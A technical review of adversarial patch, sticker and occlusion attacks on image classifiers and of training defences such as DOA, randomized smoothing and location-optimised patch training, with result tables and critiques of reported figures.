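| Patch area | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face models ahead of natural | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
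| Sign models ahead of natural | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On faces, norm training does serious harm with a 5 per cent patch but helps with a 20 per cent patch. At 5 per cent, the effect also differs between faces and signs, so results from one patch size or one kind of image don't establish the effect of norm training in general. For other attacks, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* similarly recommends testing a range of sizes, from one that barely affects accuracy to one that greatly reduces it, and shows that a badly chosen range can make one attack look stronger than another.

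The paper's summary tables understate how well conventional defences work on faces. They list curriculum training at bound 16 and smoothing at σ = 1 as the best conventional settings, but at every size except 25 per cent, Mądry's method at bound 4 with 50 steps beats that curriculum model, and smoothing at σ = 0.5 beats σ = 1. At 10 per cent, smoothing at σ = 0.5 is 23 points better than at σ = 1.

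#### Clean accuracy

On traffic signs, curriculum training at bound 32 is less accurate than natural training under patches of 5 and 10 per cent, but its accuracy on clean signs is only 63.8 per cent. It keeps about 94 per cent of its clean accuracy under the smallest patch, compared with 90 per cent at bound 16 and 77 per cent for natural training. On faces, differences in clean accuracy explain little of the reversal. Under the smallest patch, the curriculum model at bound 16 keeps about half of its clean accuracy, while the natural model keeps about four fifths.

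In the patch experiments, smoothing at σ = 1 gave 98.8 per cent accuracy on clean faces, higher than at σ = 0.5. In the separate experiments with faint noise, it gave 93.0 per cent. Heavier smoothing noise normally lowers accuracy, as it did in the faint-noise experiments, so either the 98.8 per cent figure is wrong or the two sets of experiments used different models.

#### How many images the scores cover

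The paper gives these percentages to two decimal places, which is enough to work out how many images were tested, because each score must correspond to a whole number of images. Under attack, the natural and norm-trained scores fit 922 faces and 1,148 signs, the sizes of the two validation sets. The patch test on faces therefore seems to have used photographs that Wu and colleagues had also used to choose between versions of a model during training. The count of 922 also settles a discrepancy between two tables, which give the curriculum model 19.02 and 19.20 per cent on faces at the largest patch size. Only 19.20 per cent matches a whole number of faces, 177 of 922.

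The smoothed and clean scores are consistent with totals of 855 faces and 867 signs. Leaving out images that already belong to the patch's target class would explain these smaller totals, since the patch pushes the classifier towards the right answer on those images. If the larger sets include them, the natural and norm-trained scores are somewhat too high relative to the smoothed ones. The 67 extra faces are too few to undo the reversal, which is based on gaps of 299 images at 5 per cent and 127 at 20 per cent. The 281 extra signs outnumber the curriculum model's lead of 127 at the smallest size, but the patch would help both models on those signs, so they probably don't account for the lead.

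### Why these attacks are weaker than ROA

ROA computes new colours for each image and chooses where to put them. The eyeglass and sticker attacks also work on one image at a time, but their masks are fixed. The patch attack uses a single patch for many images and places it at random. A classifier's accuracy under the patch attack is therefore a loose upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who could fit the patch to each image and choose its position.

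How much an attack loses by sharing one pattern is clear from Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, which includes two of the three researchers behind ROA. They attacked a naturally trained VGGFace network for 100 people with eyeglass frames. When several photographs had to share one pair of frames, the attack maximised the lowest loss among them:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{i=1,\dots,N} L\big(\theta,\, x_i + M\delta,\, y_i\big)$$

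Here M is the mask of the frames and δ is the change inside it. The attack succeeded on 99 per cent of faces with one photograph per pair (N = 1), 91 per cent with 5, 52 per cent with 10 and 23 per cent with 20. The region was the same each time.

The natural face model's 80.7 per cent under the smallest patch may mean only that one small patch can't fool it on many faces at once, so it doesn't show that the model can cope with losing 5 per cent of the picture. The shared patch might work better on the norm-trained models because their errors are more alike from face to face. If so, an attack fitted to each photograph could shrink or remove natural training's lead. Wu and colleagues' patch scores can't distinguish this explanation from a real weakness to small occlusions in the norm-trained models.

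It also matters whether an attack aims for a particular class. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten targeted patches of 50 by 50 pixels, also 5 per cent of the image, and tested them on networks not used to make the patches. Three naturally trained networks lost 20 to 28 points of accuracy and classified 2 to 11 per cent of images as the target class. Three norm-trained networks lost 13 to 16 points but classified at most 0.5 per cent of images as the target. Since the patches caused errors in the norm-trained networks but almost never the intended ones, an attack designed to cause any error, as ROA is, might have lowered their accuracy further.

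Those ImageNet results also conflict with the face results at the same size, because the norm-trained ImageNet networks lost less accuracy than the naturally trained ones. But Pintor and colleagues computed their patches on naturally trained networks, which probably made the patches less effective against norm-trained ones.

All of these experiments altered digital images. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker with real stickers faces more constraints, such as printing and lighting, so a classifier should do at least as well against a physical attack as against a digital one.

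### Too hard to learn, or the wrong attack

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the weak results. The training might have failed to produce a robust classifier because norm-bounded attacks are too hard to learn from. Or it might have made the classifiers robust to norm-bounded attacks, but these are too unlike eyeglasses and stickers for the robustness to carry over. They favoured the second explanation and tested it by attacking the same kinds of models with the faint noise that the defences were meant to resist.

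The table pairs noise and occlusion attacks that lower the natural model's accuracy by about the same amount, because the scores are most informative in those cases. All the noise attacks used 20 PGD steps.

| Defence | Faint noise | Natural | Defended | Occlusion | Natural | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, curriculum, bound 16 | 2/255 per value | 44.0 | 88.1 | 10% patch | 41.2 | 34.4 |
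| Signs, curriculum, bound 16 | 8/255 per value | 24.7 | 86.8 | Stickers | 25.0 | 42.5 |
| Faces, smoothing, σ = 1 | L2 length 2 | 22.1 | 88.5 | 15% patch | 19.4 | 33.8 |
| Signs, smoothing, σ = 0.25 | L2 length 1 | 25.8 | 55.7 | Stickers | 25.0 | 62.5 |

In the first three rows, the defence gains 44 to 66 points against noise but gains far less, or even loses points, against occlusion. Training clearly worked against noise, so the mismatch explanation fits these rows well. The last row shows no evidence of a mismatch. Smoothing scored 7 points higher against stickers than against L2 noise of similar strength, although its proof covers only L2 changes. That difference means little, because the sticker score comes from 40 stop signs and the noise score from all 16 sign types.

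The noise attacks were also fairly weak. On faces, going from 7 to 20 steps at 16/255 cut the accuracy of the curriculum model trained at bound 8 from 31.5 to 9.6 per cent. The sticker attack ran for up to 1,000 steps, so part of the apparent gap between noise and occlusion may come from the extra steps. At the smaller noise limits in the table, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the curriculum scores by less than a point.

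Difficulty in learning also matters, because it prevents a defender from removing the mismatch by training with a larger bound. A sticker can change a pixel value by up to 255/255, but ordinary adversarial training failed at 16/255. The curriculum reached 32/255 only with a large loss of clean accuracy, which fell to 80.9 per cent on faces and 65.6 per cent on signs.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, that ImageNet defences had little robustness to attacks absent from training. Their test suite included four new attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) treats the problem as the gap between the average loss on the training images under the attack used in training and the expected loss on new images under the attack the classifier eventually meets. Adding a penalty called variation regularization to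 adversarial training improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. Such a penalty is not always necessary, since researchers in malware detection had already found, as Wu and colleagues noted, that training against norm-bounded changes could protect a classifier from attacks that real malware could carry out.

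## Training classifiers on rectangular occlusion attacks

If norm training does little against stickers and patches because faint noise is the wrong attack to learn from, a defender can train on windows instead. This is the idea behind Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). It keeps the min-max form of adversarial training and replaces the noise with a window:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m \in M,\; d \in [0,1]^n} L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x + m\odot d,\,y\big)\Big]$$

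M again holds one mask for every position of the window, and ROA stands in for the inner maximum.

Training starts from a network already trained on unaltered images. For each image, the trainer runs ROA and updates the network on the occluded image with its true label. The attack has to run again in every pass, because the windows that cause errors change as the network learns. Wu and colleagues used rectangles of 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels on faces, which cover about 10 per cent of the image. On road signs they used rectangles of 10 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, which cover about 5 per cent.

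### Stop signs under stickers

The best DOA model recognised 90.5 per cent of stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, compared with 25 per cent for natural training and 62.5 per cent for randomized smoothing. It was trained using exhaustive search, 7 by 7 windows and 30 PGD steps. The model trained using gradient-guided search and otherwise the same settings recognised 84 per cent. Wu and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of search method, window size and number of PGD steps.

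| Rectangle and search | 7 PGD steps | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, exhaustive | 85.0 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| 7 × 7, guided | 79.5 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| 10 × 5, exhaustive | 71.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 10 × 5, guided | 78.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

Every combination beat smoothing, so the benefit of training on windows does not depend on careful tuning. The advantage of the exhaustive search over the guided search is much less clear. The eight exhaustive scores average 81.9 per cent and the eight guided scores average 81.1. The exhaustive scores also vary far more, from 71 to 90.5, and the headline comparison uses the most favourable of them.

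Square windows did better than oblong ones, by about 5 points on average. The number of PGD steps had no consistent effect. The test has only 40 signs, and the same 40 were used to choose the best combination, so 90.5 per cent is probably somewhat too high. But the scores are multiples of half a point, and several of the matching clean accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of images. Each figure is therefore probably an average over about five trained networks, which would make the table less noisy than 40 signs would suggest.

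#### The cost in clean accuracy

DOA made the sign classifier less accurate on unaltered signs. The naturally trained model classified 98.7 per cent of the full validation set correctly. The DOA model that best resisted stickers classified 92.5 per cent correctly, the lowest of the sixteen, and made nearly six times as many errors as the naturally trained model. A model trained with the same settings but with the guided search reached 95.8 per cent. The guided search gave higher clean accuracy in all eight such pairs, by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

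One possible reason is that the exhaustive search more often hides the part of the sign that identifies it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a 7 by 7 window caused a classifier to read a 45 mph speed limit sign as 30 mph. If the window covers the digits, the network is trained to identify a number that is not visible in the image. Faces have no single spot like that, and DOA reduced clean accuracy on the 470 test photographs only slightly, to between 97.5 and 98.7 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for natural training.

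*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of plain masks, with no adversarial content.

### Where protection ends on faces

DOA models were much more accurate against eyeglass-frame attacks than the best norm-trained and smoothed models. Exhaustive search had a small advantage, and the rectangle's shape hardly mattered once the training attack used enough PGD steps.

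The patch experiments show how far the protection extends beyond the window size used in training. All four DOA models in the table were trained with 50 PGD steps on windows covering about 10 per cent of the photograph.

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| 100 × 50, exhaustive | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
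| 100 × 50, guided | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 24.6 |
| 70 × 70, exhaustive | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| 70 × 70, guided | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

The model trained on 100 by 50 rectangles with the exhaustive search kept 97.83 per cent accuracy at 10 per cent coverage, and 97.18 per cent when the patch was 50 per cent larger than the training window. Accuracy then fell to 81.24 per cent at 20 per cent coverage and 24.19 per cent at 25 per cent. That last drop of 57 points came from enlarging the patch from about 100 to 112 pixels a side. At the larger size, the model was only 5 points more accurate than the best norm-trained model.

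The drop in accuracy comes at a different patch size for each model. Models trained with the guided search, which takes less compute, sometimes stay accurate at larger sizes than those trained with the exhaustive search. At 20 per cent coverage, the guided 70 by 70 model is 29 percentage points more accurate than the exhaustive one. The test may cause some of this unevenness. Wu and colleagues designed one patch for each model and size on 27 photographs, then used it on the whole validation set. The results therefore depend a good deal on luck, since a model can look safe just because the optimisation failed to find a patch that works on most faces.

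As with the norm-trained models, these scores are weak evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker who fits the patch to each face, and the paper reports no accuracy for DOA models under ROA. At the largest patch sizes, part of the drop in accuracy may come from hiding the face. Testing a blank patch of the same size would have shown whether it does.

### Patches on road signs

Sign classifiers show no comparable sharp drop. The models in this table were trained with 30 PGD steps on windows covering 5 per cent of the image.

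| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| 10 × 5, exhaustive | 94.0 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 68.1 | 55.6 |
| 10 × 5, guided | 93.8 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 54.4 |
| 7 × 7, exhaustive | 92.3 | 89.0 | 82.9 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 55.9 |
| 7 × 7, guided | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

Every model stays above 54 per cent even at five times the training area. The exhaustive search trains the better model at every patch size with oblong windows, and the guided search does with square ones.

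Repeating the training with 50 PGD steps gave the guided search an even larger lead for square windows, 89.3 to 76.0 per cent under a 10 per cent patch. That gap is suspect because the exhaustive model in the patch test was probably an unlucky training run. Its clean score there corresponds to 112 errors on 867 signs, whereas the exhaustive model's clean score in the sticker experiments implies only about 81 errors on all 1,148 signs, which include those 867. The two scores must therefore come from different trained networks. Still, the sign results give no reason to use the exhaustive search during training, when the guided one needs about a third of the computation.

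### Triangles, hearts and face masks

Real stickers need not be rectangular. Wu and colleagues also attacked their models using three other fixed shapes: a group of triangles and a circle, one large triangle, and a heart covering 8 per cent of the face. They plotted the results without giving numbers and concluded that the robustness from DOA extended to all three shapes, for both faces and signs. Models trained with DOA also did better than naturally trained ones under an L0 attack.

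Tong and colleagues ran a harder test. They retrained five face recognition networks with DOA and attacked them with eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20 per cent of the image, and face masks. A cloth mask cannot carry a finely printed pattern, so the mask attack optimises a grid of 16 by 8 colours and warps it to fit the face.

The retrained VGGFace network kept more than 70 per cent accuracy against frames and stickers, but masks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on four of the five networks. The exception was FaceNet, where DOA cut the mask attack's success rate from 100 to 24 per cent but gave much weaker protection against frames and stickers. A mask hides the nose and mouth and is probably larger than any rectangle used in training. Size could therefore explain most of the failures, but it doesn't explain why FaceNet shows the opposite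 pattern.

### Faint noise against DOA models

To test the converse, whether training on windows protects against norm-bounded noise, Wu and colleagues attacked their DOA models with 20 steps of L-infinity PGD. The ranges cover two rectangle shapes and both searches.

| Training | Limit 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, natural | 44.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Faces, DOA | 33.4–40.6 | 0.4–3.4 | 0 |
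| Signs, natural | 89.5 | 61.6 | 24.7 |
| Signs, DOA | 89.5–91.8 | 76.6–79.5 | 39.0–46.9 |

With noise limited to 8/255, the DOA face models and the naturally trained one all score zero, so those results can't show whether DOA did any harm. At 2/255, all four DOA models score 3 to 11 points below the natural one. The DOA sign models score 14 to 22 points above natural training at 8/255. Wu and colleagues called DOA "largely unhelpful" against such noise, which fits the face results but understates the improvement on signs. Norm training does far better, though, with the curriculum model reaching 86.8 per cent on signs at 8/255.

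### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

No classifier in these experiments resists both windows and noise well. In the toy problem of Tramèr and Boneh, a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strong feature x₀ and the d weak features follow

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim N(\eta y,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

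The weak features are independent, and α is a positive constant. If d = 10,000 and α = 2, the mean of each weak feature is shifted towards the label by only 0.02, a fiftieth of the feature's standard deviation. The sum of the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7 per cent of the time.

Let S∞ be the L-infinity changes of size up to 2η, and S₁ the L1 changes of size up to 2. Writing R(f; S) for the error rate of a classifier f under the worst change in S, the theorem is that every f satisfies

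$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(f;S_\infty) + R(f;S_1)\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that gives the same answer to everything already achieves an average error of one half.

The reason is that the two attacks can make inputs with opposite labels look identical. The noise attacker leaves the strong feature unchanged and shifts every weak feature by 2η, so the weak features now lean towards the wrong label. The L1 attacker uses its whole budget to reverse the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged. After the noise attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. An input labelled −1 has exactly the same distribution after the L1 attack, so any answer the classifier gives is right for one input and wrong for the other.

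The argument also works for windows. If −1 and +1 are both valid values, a window that covers the strong feature can reverse it and leave any other features it covers unchanged. So in this toy problem, no classifier can do well against both a window and faint noise.

Photographs may not resemble the toy problem. The proof needs a single strong feature within the window's reach and noise that can reverse all the other evidence. The conflict between robustness to noise and robustness to occlusion largely disappears if there are instead three independent strong features, each right 95 per cent of the time and too far apart for one window to reach two of them. Small noise cannot reverse any of them, so a majority vote is right 99.3 per cent of the time under noise. A window can reverse one, so the vote is certain to survive only if all three started out right, which happens 85.7 per cent of the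 time.

A stop sign is closer to this version, because its colour, outline and lettering cover most of the surface and noise of 8/255 cannot turn red into white. A speed limit sign, whose label depends on a few pixels of one digit, is closer to the original. The theorem therefore does not show that DOA must fail against noise, and the gains on signs are weak evidence that a classifier can have both kinds of robustness.

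Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict on real images than in the theorem. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against L-infinity noise of 4/255, against L1 noise, and against whichever of the two gave the higher loss on each image. The models trained on a single type of noise classified 71.0 per cent of images correctly under L-infinity noise and 66.2 per cent under L1 noise. The combined model classified 61.1 per cent correctly under both, about 5 points below the 66.2 that would be possible without a conflict. Kang and colleagues found a larger conflict on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where adding L-infinity attacks to L1 training cut a normalised score for L1 robustness from 87 to 62 at the largest attack size. Neither experiment tested window attacks. The L1 limit on CIFAR-10 was equivalent to switching about eight colour values from black to white, while a 5 by 5 window contains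 75 colour values.

### Training on windows and noise together

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) included training on windows, mainly for video classifiers, with a window at a random position in each frame. A model trained on noise had 49.0 per cent accuracy under noise and 5.0 per cent under windows, while a model trained on windows had 69.0 per cent under windows and 12.5 per cent under noise. The window-trained model had 54.0 per cent accuracy when the attacker controlled a border ten pixels wide, although the border covers about a third of the frame and was not used in training.

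They then compared ways of training on both attacks at once. The "avg" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh trains on an example from every attack, and "max" trains only on the most damaging example for each image. A third method, from Maini, Wong and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), builds a single perturbation over many steps, each time using the attack whose step raises the loss most. In that paper, the method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against three norms together from 40.6 to 47.0 per cent.

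Lo and Patel proposed a fourth method, MultiBN. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their mean and variance, and these statistics differ between clean, noisy and occluded images. MultiBN keeps a separate set of these layers for each type of image, and a second network decides which set to use. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a 12 by 12 window, which covers 14 per cent of the image. The training included only noise and window attacks.

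| Training | Clean | Noise, 8/255 | Window | Border | 30 scattered pixels | Right on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Avg | 86.4 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 67.8 | 28.1 |
| Max | 87.7 | 46.3 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 73.6 | 33.7 |
| Single perturbation | 93.0 | 52.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 59.6 | 2.2 |
| MultiBN | 94.2 | 49.7 | 74.9 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 36.9 |

The simple "max" strategy gives one network substantial accuracy against both noise and a large window, which neither kind of training alone did for the video models. The single-perturbation method produced resistance to noise but almost none to windows, so a method's success against several norms does not predict its success against occlusion.

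MultiBN's lead depends on its second network choosing the right layers for each input. On video, windows cut accuracy to 7.7 per cent when the layers for noise handled them. Lo and Patel tried an attack that also aimed to mislead the second network, and it worked less well than the ordinary one. But their attacks took only five steps by default, and they tested each type separately. An attacker who adds faint noise around a window would give the second network an image that fits neither category. Tramèr and Boneh found that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 65.7 per cent against the worse of noise and rotation to 56.0 per cent when the attacker blended them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) introduced datasets that combine physical patches with natural noise.

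Training time is a further obstacle, because "avg" and "max" run every attack on every image. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) run one attack per step instead. They choose the attack by how much recent training on it lowered the losses, with a bonus for attacks they have seldom used. Over 21 attack types on CIFAR-10, this gave 51.8 per cent average robust accuracy. Training on all 21 at every step gave 51.5 per cent and took about 20 times as long. None of the 21 is a window that the attacker can place anywhere, so the method's value for occlusion is untested.

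The clearest recent evidence that noise can help against patches comes from object detectors, which locate and name things in an image. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on small patches together with noise of 4/255 over the whole image. They placed each patch randomly on an object, divided the patch into 64 squares and kept the half with the largest gradients. The scores are average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, for people carrying an adversarial patch.

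| Training | Score under patch attack |
|---|---|
| Natural | 37.3 |
| Noise only | 56.1 |
| Patches only | 35.4 |
| Patches and noise | 72.8 |
| Patches and noise, squares chosen by gradient | 77.6 |

Training the detector on patches alone did nothing, whereas DOA worked for classifiers. One difference is that these training patches could change each value by at most 64/255, while DOA's occlusions were unbounded. The detector also had to process several objects per image. When Li and colleagues enlarged the training patches, the score rose from 78.3 to 80.4, then fell to 63.4 when the patch's side reached 57 per cent of the object's diagonal. They suspect that patches this large destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. The same problem could limit any attempt to train DOA on larger windows to shift the point at which its accuracy on faces drops sharply.

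The benefit also varied between detectors. Combined training raised the score from 2.4 to 56.3 on a second detector, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 on a third. Noise training alone lowered the third detector's score to 29.9.

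## Moving the patch while optimising its content

ROA chooses the window's position with a grey rectangle before it computes any colours, so the window can end up where no colours fool the classifier. Rao, Stutz and Schiele avoid this in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* by letting the patch move while its colours change. They used the attack for training and testing. They also varied its length, and for one trained classifier a longer attack more than tripled the error.

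### One colour step, then one trial move

The attack runs as follows on each image.

1. Place a patch with random colours at a random permitted position.
2. Run the classifier, record the loss l, and compute the gradient for the pixels in the patch.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Try the patch, with its new colours, two pixels further up, down, left and right.
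5. If the best of these four trials gives a loss above l, keep that move. Otherwise leave the patch where it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 for T steps, and return the patch that gave the highest loss.

Step 3 is the same masked PGD step that ROA uses to fill its window.

A variant tries one random direction instead of four, which reduces the forward passes per step from five to two. Ecosyste.ms' *adversarial-patch-training*, a catalogue entry for the released code, lists ε as 0.1 in training and 0.05 in testing, or about 26 and 13 on the scale from 0 to 255.

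The published algorithm has two flaws. It compares the loss after moving the patch with the loss from before the colour step, so it can accept a move because the colour step raised the loss, even if the loss would have been higher without the move. Fixing this would take one more forward pass per step. The algorithm also picks the best direction before checking whether that move is allowed. If it isn't, the patch stays where it is, even when another move would have raised the loss.

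### What each search can miss

ROA searches the whole image using only a grey patch. The moving-patch method uses colours that the attacker might really use, but it tries only neighbouring positions, so the patch can get stuck where every short move lowers the loss.

The three-pixel classifier from the discussion of ROA shows that the result depends on the window's starting position and colour. Suppose the pixels lie in the order a, b, c and the one-pixel window moves one place at a time. If it starts over b with white content, moving to c lowers the margin from 4.6 to about 0.1, and the next colour step causes a misclassification. If it starts over b with black content, the margin is 0.6. Moving would raise it to 1.0 at a or 3.5 at c, so the window stays at b and the attack fails. Starting over a fails with either colour. Both versions of ROA missed the successful window at c. The moving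 search finds it from some starts but not others, so it needs restarts.

Colours optimised for one position may be useless at another. *TAPDreamer* (2026) measured this on FastWAM, a robot-control model, over 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Patches optimised separately for each of four corners all reduced the robot's success rate to zero. When the researchers copied the upper-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5 to 95.0 per cent of trials, about as often as with a random patch. A search that judged those corners by moving the finished patch would have rejected all three. The problem should be milder for Rao and colleagues' attack, which moves the patch only two pixels at a time and starts moving it before its colours are finished.

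### Keeping the patch out of the centre

Rao and colleagues kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels of a 32 by 32 image. They assumed that the features a person needs to recognise the object lie there, so a patch near the border should leave the correct label unchanged. They found that without this rule, covering the object lowered accuracy considerably, even for a classifier trained on patches of random noise. The rule is only approximate, since many objects extend well beyond the central square.

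An 8 by 8 patch has 625 possible positions in the image, and the rule leaves 336 of them. Because the patch moves two pixels at a time, a single run can reach only about a quarter of those.

ROA has no such rule and may hide the object, so the two sets of scores measure different things. An accuracy of 55 per cent against patches near the border is not directly comparable with SAT's 51.0 per cent under 7 by 7 windows placed anywhere, especially as the networks, patch sizes and numbers of attack steps also differ.

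Any 8 by 8 patch fits inside a 9 by 9 window, so on the same classifier an attacker with the larger window and no forbidden area can do at least as much damage. Yet Rao and colleagues' 8 by 8 attack left their naturally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with no correct answers, while the exhaustive version of ROA left Naseer and colleagues' with 8.6 per cent correct at 9 by 9. This suggests that ROA had not found all the successful windows, but does not prove it, because the classifiers were different.

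#### Choosing 8 by 8 pixels

To choose a patch size, Rao and colleagues attacked naturally trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German road-sign dataset with 43 classes. They used square patches from 1 to 11 pixels a side, with 50 steps, three restarts and all four directions. They plotted the results without listing the values. Error rose with patch size on both datasets and levelled off on CIFAR-10 at about 8 by 8 pixels, where this attack gives an error of 99.6 per cent. On GTSRB, error fell slightly at 11 by 11.

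They suggest that the largest patches had too little room to move. An 11 by 11 patch just fits between the central square and the edge of the image, which leaves it 84 positions, all flush with the edge.

The rest of the experiments used 8 by 8 patches, each covering 6.25 per cent of the image and holding 192 colour values. At this size the natural CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong almost every time, so the experiments can show how much training helps but not how small a patch must be for the natural classifier to withstand it. The result can also change abruptly with patch size. In the robot experiments, enlarging the patch from 3.35 to 3.96 per cent of the image cut the success rate from 65.6 to 3.9 per cent.

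### Training on moving patches

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on batches in which half the images were clean and half had a patch. The training attack ran for 25 steps from one start. For comparison, they trained one network on patches of random noise and others on adversarial patches that did not move.

They tested each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 1,273 road signs. An image counted as robust only if all 33 runs of the attack failed: 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000. The table gives error rates in per cent. The "moving" columns are for the attack that tries all four directions.

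| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Random position | Moving | GTSRB: clean | Random position | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Random noise patches | 9.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial, random position | 9.1 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial, one trial direction | 8.7 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
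| Adversarial, four trial directions | 8.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

Training on moving patches reduced the error under attack from 100 to 45.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 98.8 to 10.6 per cent on GTSRB. Training on random noise barely changed the error on CIFAR-10.

On road signs, a patch fixed near the top-left corner raised the natural classifier's error to only 12.5 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent for patches at random positions. Training on patches fixed in that corner protected less against patches elsewhere than training on random noise did.

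Training on patched images did not raise the clean error, which fell from 9.7 to 8.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 2.7 per cent on GTSRB. DOA, by contrast, made its best sign classifier clearly less accurate on unaltered signs. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ enough from clean ones that training on them does not interfere with classifying clean images. Keeping half of each batch clean and the centre of each image uncovered probably helped too, since the network rarely had to classify a sign whose digits were hidden.

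The classifier trained with four directions also resisted universal patches, which use the same content on every image. A universal patch aimed at a single CIFAR-10 class caused 74.8 per cent error on the natural classifier but 9.1 per cent on this one, barely above its clean error. Patches fitted to each image still fooled this classifier in more than a third of cases, so a test with only universal patches would have missed most of its remaining weakness.

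#### Whether the moves are worth their cost

Trying four directions adds computation to each training step, and the attacker could use that computation for more colour steps instead. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared training attacks that used 50 forward passes per image. This count excludes the backward passes, which only the colour steps need. The table also includes an estimate of the full computation, which counts one gradient as three forward passes. The errors are for the moving attack with four directions.

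| Training attack | Steps | Forward passes | Estimated computation | CIFAR-10 error | GTSRB error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 25 | 25 | 75 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Random position | 50 | 50 | 150 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| One direction | 25 | 50 | 100 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four directions | 10 | 50 | 70 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Four directions | 25 | 125 | 175 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

At 25 steps, moving the patch in the best of four directions cuts the CIFAR-10 error by 18 points. But doubling the colour steps at a random position cuts it by nearly 28 points and takes less computation. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper therefore came from patches that never moved during training. On GTSRB, the less compute-intensive version with one direction did best.

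Rao and colleagues trained one network per setting, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. On GTSRB, for example, doubling the steps at a random position raised the error by 3.6 points, which is hard to explain any other way.

### How attack effort changes the verdict

The test attack's length matters even more. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 error under patches fixed at random positions. All columns use three restarts except the last, which uses 30.

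| Training | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random noise patches | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial, random position | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

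For the classifier trained on adversarial patches at random positions, the error is 16.4 per cent after 10 steps, 18.1 after 100 and 57.2 after 1,000. An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would reasonably but wrongly conclude that more steps would add little. The error rose by 19 points between 500 and 1,000 steps, so even the longest attack may have stopped too early.

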